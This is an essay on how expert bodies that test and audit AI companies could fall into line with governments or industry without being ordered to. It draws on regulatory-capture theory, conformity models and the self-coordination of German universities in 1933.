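# How expert institutions that oversee AI could be captured through self-coordination

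## What self-coordination and capture are, and who checks AI

An institution self-coordinates when it brings its staff, rules or findings into line with a powerful actor's wishes without being ordered to, or goes further than its orders require. Self-coordination matters most for expert bodies, whose authority rests on specialist knowledge, such as universities, professional associations, journals, standards committees, auditors and testing institutes. Such a body can lose its independence without receiving an order or a bribe. The usual protections, such as anti-corruption rules and legal limits on what a minister may command, apply to what outsiders do, so they are not triggered if no outsider acts.

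The puzzle is now a practical problem for artificial intelligence. A small but growing number of organisations test advanced AI systems or audit the companies that build them, and nearly all of these organisations depend on those companies, or on a government, for something essential to their work.

### The German term

"Self-coordination" translates the German *Selbstgleichschaltung*, which adds *selbst* ("self") to *Gleichschaltung*, a compound of the words for "same" and "switching". In electrical engineering, *Gleichschaltung* meant wiring several switches so that one master switch works them all. The Nazi government used the term for its programme to bring German institutions under party control. Reimann (1986), in *The defeat of the German universities 1933*, credits *Selbstgleichschaltung* to the historian Karl Dietrich Bracher and explains it as the universities' voluntary alignment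 with the political system. Reimann also calls this "obedience in advance" and notes that nobody forced any scholar or institution to declare loyalty in the first weeks of Nazi rule. He uses the word as an accusation, to restore the professors' role to a story that the universities' own histories had told mainly as one of outside coercion.

Self-coordination is voluntary only in the sense that nobody ordered the institution to do the particular thing it did. Rossol and Ziemann (2023), in *Ausnahmerecht, Gewalt und Selbstgleichschaltung*, set it alongside mass arrests and coordination from above, in which the regime abolished most organisations outside the party or merged them into its own. An institution whose members are afraid can therefore still coordinate itself.

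Historians also disagree about motive. Many explain self-coordination by shared belief, but O'Byrne's *‘Self-Coordination’ and Its Origins* (2022) argues that much of it comes from the wish to keep an organisation alive, and that at its core the term describes "voluntary adaptation". A definition that leaves motive open is more useful for studying oversight, because conviction, ambition and fear can all lead people to alter a report in the same way.

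A closely related idea is over-compliance, which means doing more than a law or order requires, either to avoid a feared sanction or to win favour. Suppose a ministry tells a standards committee to drop one term from a document, and the committee cuts the whole chapter. This over-compliance counts as self-coordination because the committee went further than its orders. If the committee cuts the chapter before the ministry has said anything, there is no order to exceed, and the whole cut is self-coordination.

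### Capture, and what it takes to prove it

Capture is the lasting diversion of an oversight body from its public purpose to the interests of those it oversees or depends on. Self-coordination can lead to capture but doesn't have to, since a testing institute may anticipate a minister's wishes once, regret it and recover. An industry can also capture a regulator through bribery, without any self-coordination.

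Scholars of regulation have mostly studied capture by industry, and Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that these scholars have diagnosed it far too easily. For example, scholars have long cited an 1892 letter as evidence that the railroads captured the federal commission that regulated them. In the letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created the commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more inclined it will be to take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss answer that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen. Identifying who gained from a regulation doesn't prove capture either, because almost any regulation moves money from some people to others.

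Their own definition is much stricter. Regulation is captured when it repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who claims capture should supply:

- a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account definite enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
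- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A review in The New Rambler, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls this standard "exceptionally demanding" and notes that the editors, Carpenter and Moss, admit in a footnote that probably no case meets it without controversy. The closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry to the US airline business, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but they think false alarms are the more common mistake.

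Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree, which helps in thinking about imperfect checkers. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. They also describe corrosive capture, which makes rules or their enforcement less strict than would best serve the public. An AI tester that had become too lenient would be an example.

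Self-coordination may not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent, because a body can change thoroughly on its own without the beneficiary doing anything. They apply this requirement even to cultural capture, which works through shared outlook and social ties, so a new intellectual climate counts only if firms deliberately try to create it. The wider definition at the start of this discussion doesn't require intent, and it includes governments as well as industries as possible beneficiaries.

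A claim that a testing institute has coordinated itself is only a suspicion without evidence of a cause. Whoever makes the claim needs to explain what the institute was for, and show that its conduct moved away from that purpose because people there anticipated somebody's wishes. Evidence of that cause might be an internal memo, or a change in findings that coincided with a change of minister and with nothing new in the data.

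### Four things that look similar

If a government publishes a lawful order telling a testing institute to stop studying one risk and take up another, an institute that complies has not coordinated itself. Voters, courts and journalists can see who made the decision and hold that person to account. The 2023 US executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results was an open instruction of this type. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think tank's commentary on the models that officials use, cites the order as a sign of how much the executive can compel. A company that reported its results was obeying the order, but if it had also retrained its model to flatter the White House, it would have been doing something nobody had ordered.

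Yielding to a direct threat also differs from self-coordination, because somebody else acts first. If an official threatens to cut an institute's budget unless it changes a report, and the institute gives way, the institute may deserve blame, but a rule against such threats would apply to the official. Carpenter and Moss list threats of political or legal retaliation among the known routes to capture. The distinction is less clear when an official threatens one body and twenty others hear about it. Those twenty have received no demand, so if they change course out of fear, they have coordinated themselves.

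Evaluators can also change their conclusions because of honest persuasion. Companies and officials are sometimes right, and if a company shows an evaluator that a test was faulty, the evaluator should correct its report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI audits include structured opportunities for companies to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. A rough way to recognize honest persuasion is to ask whether the same argument would have convinced the evaluator if a graduate student had made it. This is hard to judge because people seldom know exactly why they changed their minds.

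Ordinary accountability to an elected government is the hardest of these to separate from self-coordination, because officials can coordinate themselves with a democracy too. O'Byrne argues that German officials did so from October 1918, in much the same way as officials did with dictatorship in 1933. With Germany losing the war, civil servants who were mostly loyal to the monarchy drafted the reforms that made the country a parliamentary democracy. Theodor Lewald, a senior official in the interior office, at first proposed little more than a minor subclause that would have left the substance of the imperial constitution unchanged. In a single day, 25 October, he and his team put into legal form amendments that made the chancellor answerable to parliament and subordinated the military to civilian control. Officials went on to help write the republican constitution.

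So readiness to adapt cannot be the fault in itself. The character of the regime matters, and so does the kind of work. An elected government may choose the policy its ministries produce, but a testing institute produces findings, and whether a model can help someone build a weapon does not depend on who is in power. A government can fairly decide what such an institute studies, what it spends and who runs it. If the findings start to change with the government too, accountability no longer explains the change. The choice of questions remains a grey area, since an institute might quietly drop an awkward topic before anyone has asked it to.

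### Pressure without an order: the platform case

A dispute over social media tests these distinctions. The platforms were not expert bodies, but they too faced officials who made their wishes plain without issuing a legal order. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts that Biden White House officials pressed platforms during the Covid-19 pandemic to remove posts the administration considered misinformation. The president accused Facebook of "killing people". When cooperation lagged, officials talked publicly about antitrust scrutiny and about reforming Section 230, which shields platforms from most liability for what users post. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group that filed a brief in *Murthy v. Missouri*, calls this type of pressure "jawboning" on its page about the case and says that both political parties do it.

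A platform might have deleted a post because it feared an antitrust suit, because health officials had convinced it that the post was false, or because its own rules already banned the post. The deletion would be self-coordination only if the platform guessed what officials would want and acted before they asked. The user whose post was deleted can't tell which of these happened.

A district court issued a preliminary injunction against the government, and in 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely upheld it. The Fifth Circuit found that officials had violated the First Amendment, but limited the ban to named offices, including the White House and the FBI. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion, as the National Constitution Center summarises it, held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring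 the claim, because they had not adequately traced their injuries to the officials or shown that a court order would remedy them. The Free Speech Center's *Murthy v. Missouri* notes Barrett's observation that platforms had long targeted speech they judged false or misleading.

The ruling did not make such pressure lawful. FIRE noted that the same court had unanimously reaffirmed a few weeks earlier that the government cannot censor by coercing private parties. But according to the digital-rights group EFF, a plaintiff must show that the government's dictate, rather than the platform's own judgement, caused a removal. This is hard to prove because platforms have their own right to moderate and routinely use it. *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (Sperry, 2024) concluded that such pressure may be practically impossible to challenge unless the platforms themselves sue.

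This result is awkward for self-coordination because the earlier an institution acts, the less evidence links its action to the official, and an institution that guesses well leaves no such evidence. The institution that gave in to pressure has the best evidence of it, but will often have reasons to keep quiet. The platforms' conduct should probably be sorted act by act, which the Supreme Court's decision did not do. Removals that followed a demand backed by talk of antitrust belong with threats, and any that went beyond what officials had asked for would be over-compliance.

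The Foundation for American Innovation applies this point to AI. It argues that firms whose fortunes depend on a regulator learn to anticipate its preferences, and that the government does not have to pressure an AI company that needs its contracts and export licences. This argument is about the companies, but the bodies that check them also have dependencies.

### The bodies that check AI

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot settle whether a company's safety claims are true, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Somebody outside the company has to examine those details. Four kinds of bodies do this work or set the rules for it.

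Government institutes test AI models, and their results inform the departments that buy AI and the officials who worry about its misuse. The US institute, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and was renamed again in 2026. Commerce also decides export licences for the chips that companies use to train their models, which gives it leverage over the companies whose models its institute tests. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that evaluation is "dual-use" because the access that lets a government verify a model's behaviour also lets it shape that behaviour.

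Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous abilities and check what companies say about safety. Policymakers, investors, insurers and the companies themselves have an interest in their reports. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, and what the public can read. They cite evaluators who received limited information about a model, or very little time with it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. More access should improve the tests, but Kalkar and colleagues think that evaluation done inside the company and on its terms could lead to capture.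 They come from organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they have a stake in how it develops.

Standards committees write the documents that say what a test should measure and what counts as a pass, but they don't run the tests themselves. Auditors and lawmakers borrow their wording, so changing one definition can affect every audit that follows the standard. Kalkar and colleagues call the organisations that set AI standards "nascent", and report that many of the new US bills acknowledge the lack of standards and rely on whatever federal, state and international guidance exists.

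Legally designated auditors are the newest kind. An independent verification organization, or IVO, is an evaluator that a public authority has licensed or designated to assess AI systems. California created such a designation in September 2026, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues say an IVO should issue a finding on whether a particular version of a system meets set requirements in a particular use. Regulators would rely on that finding, and so would a hospital or bank deciding whether to buy the system.

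The table sets out what each kind of body typically needs from others.

| Body | Money | Model access | Staff | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | Public budget | Agreements with companies, or a legal power to demand access | Specialists who work under political appointees | A statute or an executive decision |
| Private evaluator | Grants, or fees from the company under test | The company's invitation | Specialists whom AI companies also want to hire | Usually only a contract |
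| Standards committee | Members' dues and employers | Little directly, but members' knowledge of unpublished practice | Volunteers, often on a company's payroll | Laws and contracts that cite its standards |
| Designated auditor | Fees, or a fund that a law sets up | A legal right or a contract | The same small pool as private evaluators | A designation that the state can refuse or withdraw |

Fees from the company under test are an example of the client-pays model, in which the party being checked chooses and pays its checker. But money may not be the main constraint, because even a well-funded auditor with no clients to please would depend on the company for most of its information. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice in AI, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could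 rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

One overseer can also depend on another. A discussion draft of a federal bill, released in June 2026, would have the Commerce Department's testing centre license most of the IVOs that assess the most advanced models for catastrophic risk. An administration that had made the centre compliant would then not need to approach the IVOs one by one, because they would know that the centre renewed their licences.

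The powerful actor may thus be a government or a company, and a remedy for dependence on one can leave dependence on the other unchanged or make it worse. The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. That would protect the evaluator's findings from a president, but their protection from companies would depend on its legal power to demand access. Conversely, an evaluator that replaces company fees with a government grant no longer has to please clients but has to consider how the officials who award the grant will react.

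## Theories of why experts fall into line without orders

People work out in advance what a powerful person would object to, and then don't do it. An evaluator who wonders how the officials behind a grant will react to a report does this. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, called it the rule of anticipated reactions in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). He wanted to know how anyone could detect influence, since most of it changes conduct "without any outward appearance of change".

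Friedrich's example was a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official in the British Foreign Office. When someone privately asked Crowe how much public opinion influenced British foreign policy, he could name only one case in which it had forced the office to change course, a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich replied that Crowe had counted only the reversals. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would take a move, and by guessing correctly they avoided reversals. In 1914 the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to announce that Britain would fight alongside France and Russia because he expected the announcement to bring down the cabinet. Friedrich regarded this as influence "of the most fatal sort", though the public had not yet acted.

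When no interference is visible, there may therefore be no influence or a great deal of it. Friedrich suggested looking for a past reversal. If a person or group once caused a body to reverse a decision, they probably influence its other decisions too. By this rule, if a testing institute once withdrew a report after a minister complained, all its later reports deserve closer scrutiny. But the withdrawal might have been an honest correction, and an institute that correctly anticipated the minister's wishes from the start would have no reversal to find. The rule also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, since Friedrich's own example is a parliament restraining ministers.

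### How conformity spreads through a group

Friedrich's rule applies to a single official, but members of an institution also watch each other. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices between two actions whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter mostly used the example of riots, where each person is less likely to be arrested if the crowd is large, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures too. He also suggested applying it to the spread of Nazi party membership in Weimar Germany.

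Suppose an institute has ten members, and each must decide whether to stop criticising a minister in reports. Each member has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must stop before that member will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The member with threshold 0 stops first, which is enough for the member with threshold 1 to stop, and so on until all ten have stopped. If the member with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first member would still stop, but nobody would follow, and the other nine would remain critics. The average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

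Although nine of their ten members are identical, a journalist would probably call the first institute servile and the second brave. Granovetter, whose version of the example has 100 people, concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what their group did.

The general rule is a short equation. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have acted by step t. Then

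r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the first institute F(0) is 10%, F(10%) is 20%, and the sequence climbs to 100%. In the second, F(10%) is still 10%, so it stops there.

Granovetter found the same sensitivity when he modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25 instead of rising in even steps. When the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, was below about 12.2, no more than about six people acted. Just above that value, nearly everyone did. A wider spread puts more people at the low end, where a cascade begins, so a varied group may cascade more easily than a uniform one with the same average.

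Friendship can matter as much as the thresholds. Granovetter imagined someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100 where 48 have acted. If this person knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of whom have acted, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins in. Two professional bodies that recruit from the same pool could also behave very differently by chance. If crowds of 100 form at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, about 37% of them will contain nobody willing to go first, and another 14% will have one starter whom nobody follows.

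Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found, however, that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds. A gap in the thresholds, like the one in the second institute, is therefore weak protection over time. If any one of that institute's nine critics skips a criticism out of tiredness or whim, two members are silent. That is enough to make the members with threshold 2 stop criticising, and eventually all ten stop.

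### Why silence misleads everyone

Granovetter assumed that people have complete information, but members of an institution under pressure often don't. They can see who has stopped criticising the minister but not why. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model around this gap to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. For example, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability in September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell.

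The economist Timur Kuran distinguished a person's private preference, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. Preference falsification is the practice of letting the two differ. If x is the private preference and y the public one, each on a scale from 0 (for the government) to 1 (for the opposition), a person chooses y to maximise

R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

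R is the reputational value of publicly taking side y, and it grows with the number of people who publicly take that side. N is the value of integrity, and it shrinks as a person's public position moves away from their private one. The quality of the government isn't in the sum, because one person's stance has almost no effect on who governs. A person who detests a policy can therefore still find it sensible to applaud it.

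Since reputation depends on what others say, everyone has to guess how many people will speak up, and these guesses can be self-fulfilling. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population privately supports the opposition completely, but nobody supports it publicly because everyone expects that nobody will. If people came to expect more than 15% support, everyone would publicly support the opposition, even with no change in private opinions.

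When dissenters stay silent, the government, outside observers and the dissenters themselves don't know how many there are. If the director of a testing institute hears no objection to softer wording, the staff may still disagree with it. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that people dislike falsifying their preferences, and that some find it more painful than others. Those who find it most painful would speak first, and others might quickly follow.

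One weakness of the theory is that people can easily allege hidden disagreement after the fact. Kuran himself warned that once a revolution has exposed people's grievances, a writer with a little imagination can make them fit almost any social theory.

### Copying other institutions

Conformity also spreads between institutions. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a sociology essay first published in the 1980s, describes three ways that organisations in the same field grow alike, a process it calls isomorphism. In coercive isomorphism, an organisation adapts to those it depends on. In mimetic isomorphism, nobody knows what works, so organisations copy a peer that seems successful. In normative isomorphism, members of a profession learn the same ideas of good practice and take them from one employer to the next.

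DiMaggio and Powell linked these processes to dependence on concentrated resources, unclear goals, uncertain technology and professionalisation. AI testing has most of these features, since it has few funders, a small pool of specialists and no settled method for showing that a model is safe. If a respected institute drops a politically awkward risk from its report template, other institutes may adopt the shorter template because it looks professional, without considering what the minister wants. They would still have moved towards the minister's wishes, but an investigator would find no fear or favours inside them. Good methods also spread this way, so similar templates are not evidence of capture.

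### Capture as an exchange

Economists who study capture begin with the party that gains from it. Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a good with a demand and a supply. Industries want to use the state's power, for instance to keep out competitors, and the politicians who can provide it need votes and money. Small groups do well in this market because each member gains enough to have a reason to organise, while the cost is spread thinly over everyone else.

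Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. His central thesis was that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A retrospective in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, calls this an overclaim. In the article's opening lines, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), Stigler did allow for exceptions in which the state thrusts regulation on an industry.

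An evaluator and a company can exchange favors without stating terms. The evaluator can soften a report in the hope of a renewed contract, and the company can renew the contract because the evaluator was pleasant to work with. If neither mentions the connection, the evaluator's behavior is self-coordination for gain.

Stigler's theory doesn't explain how a regulator can do an industry a favour without its political masters noticing. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole addressed this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), which models Congress, a regulated firm and the agency that supervises the firm. Congress wants to pay the firm no more than necessary, but only the firm knows whether its costs are low. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof, which it can hide but cannot invent. A low-cost firm profits by passing for a high-cost one, so it is willing to pay for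 the agency's silence. Congress cannot tell an agency that found nothing from one that is hiding what it found.

Congress can counter this by rewarding the agency for producing proof. Suppose the agency's silence is worth 10 to the firm, and any favour loses half its value because the firm has to deliver it covertly, perhaps as a future job. The agency can then gain at most 5 by keeping quiet, so Congress could offer it slightly more than 5 for proof. Congress could also reimburse more of the firm's actual costs, so that the firm gains less by passing for high-cost. If that cuts the firm's stake to 4, a reward just above 2 is enough. But a firm whose costs Congress reimburses has less reason to economise, and Laffont and Tirole accordingly found that the threat of capture leads to weaker incentives for regulated firms.

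They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation. They measured inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. The summary of another version of the paper, *The politics of government decision-making*, rejects the idea that whoever is willing to pay most captures the regulator. The result about inefficient regulation applies well to AI, where developers know much more about their models than governments do. A report with no alarming findings could mean that the model is safe, that the tests were poor, or that the evaluator left something out.

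### Capture through belief

In Stigler's and in Laffont and Tirole's accounts, people who favor an industry do so knowingly. The legal scholar James Kwak described how regulators could also favor an industry in good faith. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), his chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, covers the years before 2008, when the financial sector persuaded US regulators that deregulation was in the public interest.

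According to ProMarket's summary, Kwak argued that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people they consider higher in social, economic or intellectual status, or people in their social networks. All three mechanisms could operate in AI evaluation. An evaluator may have trained alongside a company's researchers, regard them as the best in the field and meet them every week. If one of them says an alarming result is an artefact of the test, the evaluator will probably believe it more readily than if a stranger had said it.

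In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a blog post about the chapter, Kwak wrote that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. A regulator might favour light rules because of the people she spends time with, or she might have held that view since university. Showing cultural capture would require evidence that she adopted the view after forming those relationships.

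Under the client-pays model, auditors have a conflict of interest as well as a social tie. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them. Much of an audit consists of judgement calls, such as whether a client's customer is likely to pay a debt. An auditor who hopes the answer is yes tends to notice the reasons to believe it and to examine the reasons to doubt it more severely. Each call is defensible on its own, and this year's generous call becomes the baseline for next year's. Over time, the auditor's judgements become far more generous than an outsider's would be, even though the auditor never decided to help the client.

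Moore and colleagues added a second theory, issue cycles, to explain why such conflicts of interest remain common. Public attention rises after a scandal and then fades, while the firms that benefit from the existing arrangement stay interested. This resembles Stigler's point about small groups, so the bargaining and belief accounts may operate together, with accounting firms deliberately lobbying for rules under which their auditors are biased without knowing it.

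### An evaluator's choice in one inequality

A small illustration connects most of these mechanisms. None of the theorists wrote it down, and its numbers are invented. An evaluator has found something bad about a model and must decide whether to report it. It reports if

qL < rF + H

Here q is the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the company or government will retaliate, and L is the loss if it does. On the other side, r is the chance that silence will later be discovered, F is the loss if it is, and H is the value the evaluator places on reporting for its own sake.

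Let q = 0.5, L = 10, r = 0.1, F = 20 and H = 2. The expected loss from reporting is qL = 5, while the right-hand side is rF + H = 4, so the evaluator stays silent. If r rises to 0.3, the right-hand side becomes 8 and the evaluator reports, even though its courage and the threat against it haven't changed. With the other values as they were at the start, the evaluator reports once r rises above 0.15 or q falls below 0.4. A safeguard might therefore try to lower q or L, or raise r.

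Friedrich's anticipated reactions enter through q. Granovetter's thresholds arise because q and r depend on what other evaluators do. When most keep quiet, a lone critic is easier to punish and fewer people are left to expose the silence. H is a simple version of Kuran's integrity. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a hidden finding looks the same as no finding, which explains why r is often small. Stigler's favours belong in L because the evaluator stands to lose them. Kwak's social ties can also raise L, if reporting would end a friendship. Moral seduction doesn't fit in the inequality, because an evaluator that has talked itself out of a finding has no decision to make about reporting it.

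If retaliation would close the evaluator down, L might be 1,000 instead of 10. With the other original numbers unchanged, any q above 0.004 would then be enough to silence it. An organisation with a single client or funder could rationally keep quiet even if it considered retaliation very unlikely.

The most troublesome term is q, the evaluator's estimate of the chance of retaliation, because staying silent never tests it. Suppose the true chance is 0.05 but the evaluator believes it is 0.5. It stays silent and nobody retaliates. The same thing would have happened if the true chance had been 0.95, so the evaluator has no reason to revise its belief, and may even conclude that its caution prevented retaliation. With the correct figure, the expected loss from reporting would have been 0.5 against 4, and it would readily have reported. An evaluator that thinks retaliation is unlikely when it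 is common speaks up and soon discovers its error. Experience therefore corrects too little fear much better than too much, and an exaggerated fear can last for years, even after the official who inspired it, perhaps unknowingly, has left. A silent evaluator can still learn from seeing a colleague publish a harsh report and suffer no harm.

### Telling fear, interest and conviction apart

The theories give three broad reasons why people fall into line. They may fear punishment, as Kuran's dissenters do, want a reward, as Stigler's regulators do, or sincerely believe what suits the powerful, as Kwak's regulators and Moore's auditors do. An outsider who reads only the published reports will see the same leniency in each case. The table shows what should happen to an evaluator's findings in each case if circumstances change.

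| Change | Fear | Interest | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator judges in private and anonymously | Harsher than the published finding | Harsher than the published finding | No different |
| The threat ends but the favours continue | Become harsher | Stay soft | Stay soft |
| The favours end but the threat remains | Stay soft | Become harsher | Stay soft, at least for a while |
| Exposure becomes more likely | Become harsher if the threat is not too great | Become harsher | Change little |

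Comparing private with public judgements separates conviction from the other two motives. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found in the laboratory that people's private judgements were biased in the same direction as their public ones, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The distinction matters for policy because an auditor who sincerely thinks the accounts are fine has little reason to change when threatened with sanctions. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, objected that treating the problem as deliberate corruption implies that moral appeals or the threat of sanctions can solve it.

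Fear and interest are harder to tell apart, because losing a contract is both a punishment and a missed reward. The best chance to distinguish them is when only one changes, for example if a company loses its power to retaliate but still awards contracts.

Agreement between private and public judgements doesn't prove seduction either, since an evaluator persuaded by the evidence would show the same agreement. To rule that out, researchers could randomly assign evaluators to work for the company or for its critics and give both groups the same file. If those working for the company reach more favourable verdicts, the evidence cannot explain the difference.

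Researchers can't run such an experiment on a past institution, but they can look at what its members did when the powerful actor fell. Kuran's model implies that people who supported a regime only in public will desert it quickly, and that its sincere supporters will hold out longest, as some of the Shah's did at great risk. This evidence is flawed because a new regime also rewards people for saying the right thing, so claims of having secretly disagreed all along may be further falsification. Motives can also change, and someone who first kept quiet out of fear may come to believe the official view because believing it is more comfortable. Letters, diaries and early drafts from the time are therefore better evidence of motive than anything people said afterwards.

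## Historical case study: German universities, professions and journals after 1933

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, and his government issued its first law on university staff on 7 April. In the weeks between, no national law required professors to do anything for the regime. The German case is useful for studying self-coordination because historians can compare the date of each act with the date of any order requiring it.

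The table shows the main public declarations from the Hitler regime's first months. Roßberg describes the Berlin declaration in *Statement by Berlin University instructors in support of the Hitler regime*, and Reimann lists the others. The League of German Universities was the professors' national association.

| Date in 1933 | What academics did | National orders on universities by then |
|---|---|---|
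| 28 February | Instructors at Berlin University publish a statement for the regime and ask colleagues to sign | None |
| 5 March | 300 professors endorse Hitler in an election proclamation | None |
| 21 March | The League hails a "rebirth of the German people" and accepts that scholarship should serve the national will | None |
| 3 April | The League protests against "atrocity stories" from abroad | None |
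| 12 April | The rectors' conference sets up a committee on the "more intensive assimilation" of universities into the national community | The law of 7 April, on dismissals |
| 21 April | The League praises the selection of teachers by "nobility of race and mind" | The same law |
| June | The League's new board declares "unreserved" allegiance to the Nazi world view | The same law, and a cap on Jewish students |

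The League had no authority over any university, so the government didn't need its consent for anything. Its members gave the government the appearance of scholarly approval, which it could not have created by decree.

They may still have been afraid. On the day of the Berlin statement, an emergency decree issued after the fire in the parliament building suspended civil liberties, and the police were already arresting the regime's opponents.

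### The Prussian Academy and Einstein

Albert Einstein was in the United States when Hitler took office, and in March he announced that he would not return to a country without civil liberties. The Prussian education ministry asked the Prussian Academy of Sciences, to which he belonged, to consider disciplining him. Einstein resigned on 28 March, before the Academy acted. In a press statement on 1 April, the day of the national boycott of Jewish businesses, Ernst Heymann, one of the Academy's secretaries, accused Einstein of agitating against Germany abroad and added that the Academy had no reason to regret his departure.

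Heymann's statement reflected both pressure and initiative. He knew the ministry wanted action against Einstein, but Einstein's resignation had already settled the question of discipline, and Heymann had not consulted the full membership. The physicist Max von Laue got the members to meet on 6 April to reconsider the statement, and they approved it. Max Planck, the Academy's most eminent physicist after Einstein, told a meeting in May that Einstein's work ranked with Kepler's and Newton's. He also said that Einstein's political conduct had made it impossible for him to remain a member, though it is hard to know how much of this Planck believed.

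### What the law of 7 April ordered

The Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service required the state to retire officials of "non-Aryan" descent. A regulation issued four days later applied that label to anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. The law also allowed the state to dismiss officials whose past politics made their loyalty doubtful. Most senior professors were state officials, and in May the government extended the law to university teachers who weren't.

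According to Grüttner and Kinas's *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945* (2007), the April 1933 civil service law spared front-line veterans of the First World War, close relatives of men killed in it, and officials who had held their posts since before August 1914. A further law ended the exemptions for most of these people at the end of 1935, and in 1937 the ministries turned to dismissing officials with Jewish spouses.

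Earlier estimates of the share of academics who lost their posts ranged from about 15% to 39%. Grüttner and Kinas compiled the names for 15 of the 23 universities and found 901 dismissals among 4,358 teaching staff, or 20.7%. They suspected that the other eight had lost fewer people, as most of them had in a count to 1936 by the American sociologist Edward Hartshorne. Hartshorne had found 739 dismissals at the 15 universities and 939 at all the universities. Grüttner and Kinas multiplied his total by the ratio of 901 to 739 and got about 1,145 dismissals among 6,140 staff, or 18.6%. Another 0.7% resigned for political reasons though their own posts were safe, which brings the loss to 19.3%. According to Hachtmann's review, Michael Grüttner's 2024 history of the universities gives 1,199 dismissals.

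Just over 80% of the 901 lost their posts because of their own Jewish descent or a spouse's. Facing History & Ourselves' *Controlling the Universities* cites a different breakdown by the historian Richard Evans, which covers only 1933. In it, politics was the main reason and only a third of the victims were Jewish. Grüttner and Kinas's figures are probably more reliable because they are based on named individuals, though they cover the whole period to 1945.

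The share of staff dismissed varied from 4.0% at Tübingen to 36.5% at Frankfurt. Grüttner and Kinas take the differences as a sign of how willing each university had been to accept outsiders before 1933. A university that had never appointed Jews or socialists had hardly anyone to dismiss, so Tübingen's low figure doesn't mean that it protected its staff. The number of dismissals is a poor measure of an institution's courage, because the institution with the fewest may have conformed earliest.

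### How much room the law left

Universities that carried out these dismissals were obeying an order, but the law did not forbid colleagues to object, and intervention sometimes worked. Friedrich Tobler, a botanist at the technical university in Dresden, had a Jewish wife, which usually meant dismissal in 1937. His rector, the Foreign Office and representatives of the armed forces spoke up for him, and the education ministry let him stay. Saxony's Nazi governor kept demanding his removal and finally suspended him in March 1945. Tobler was a well-known nationalist, a Swiss citizen and an expert on industrial fibres, so most people in danger could not have expected such support.

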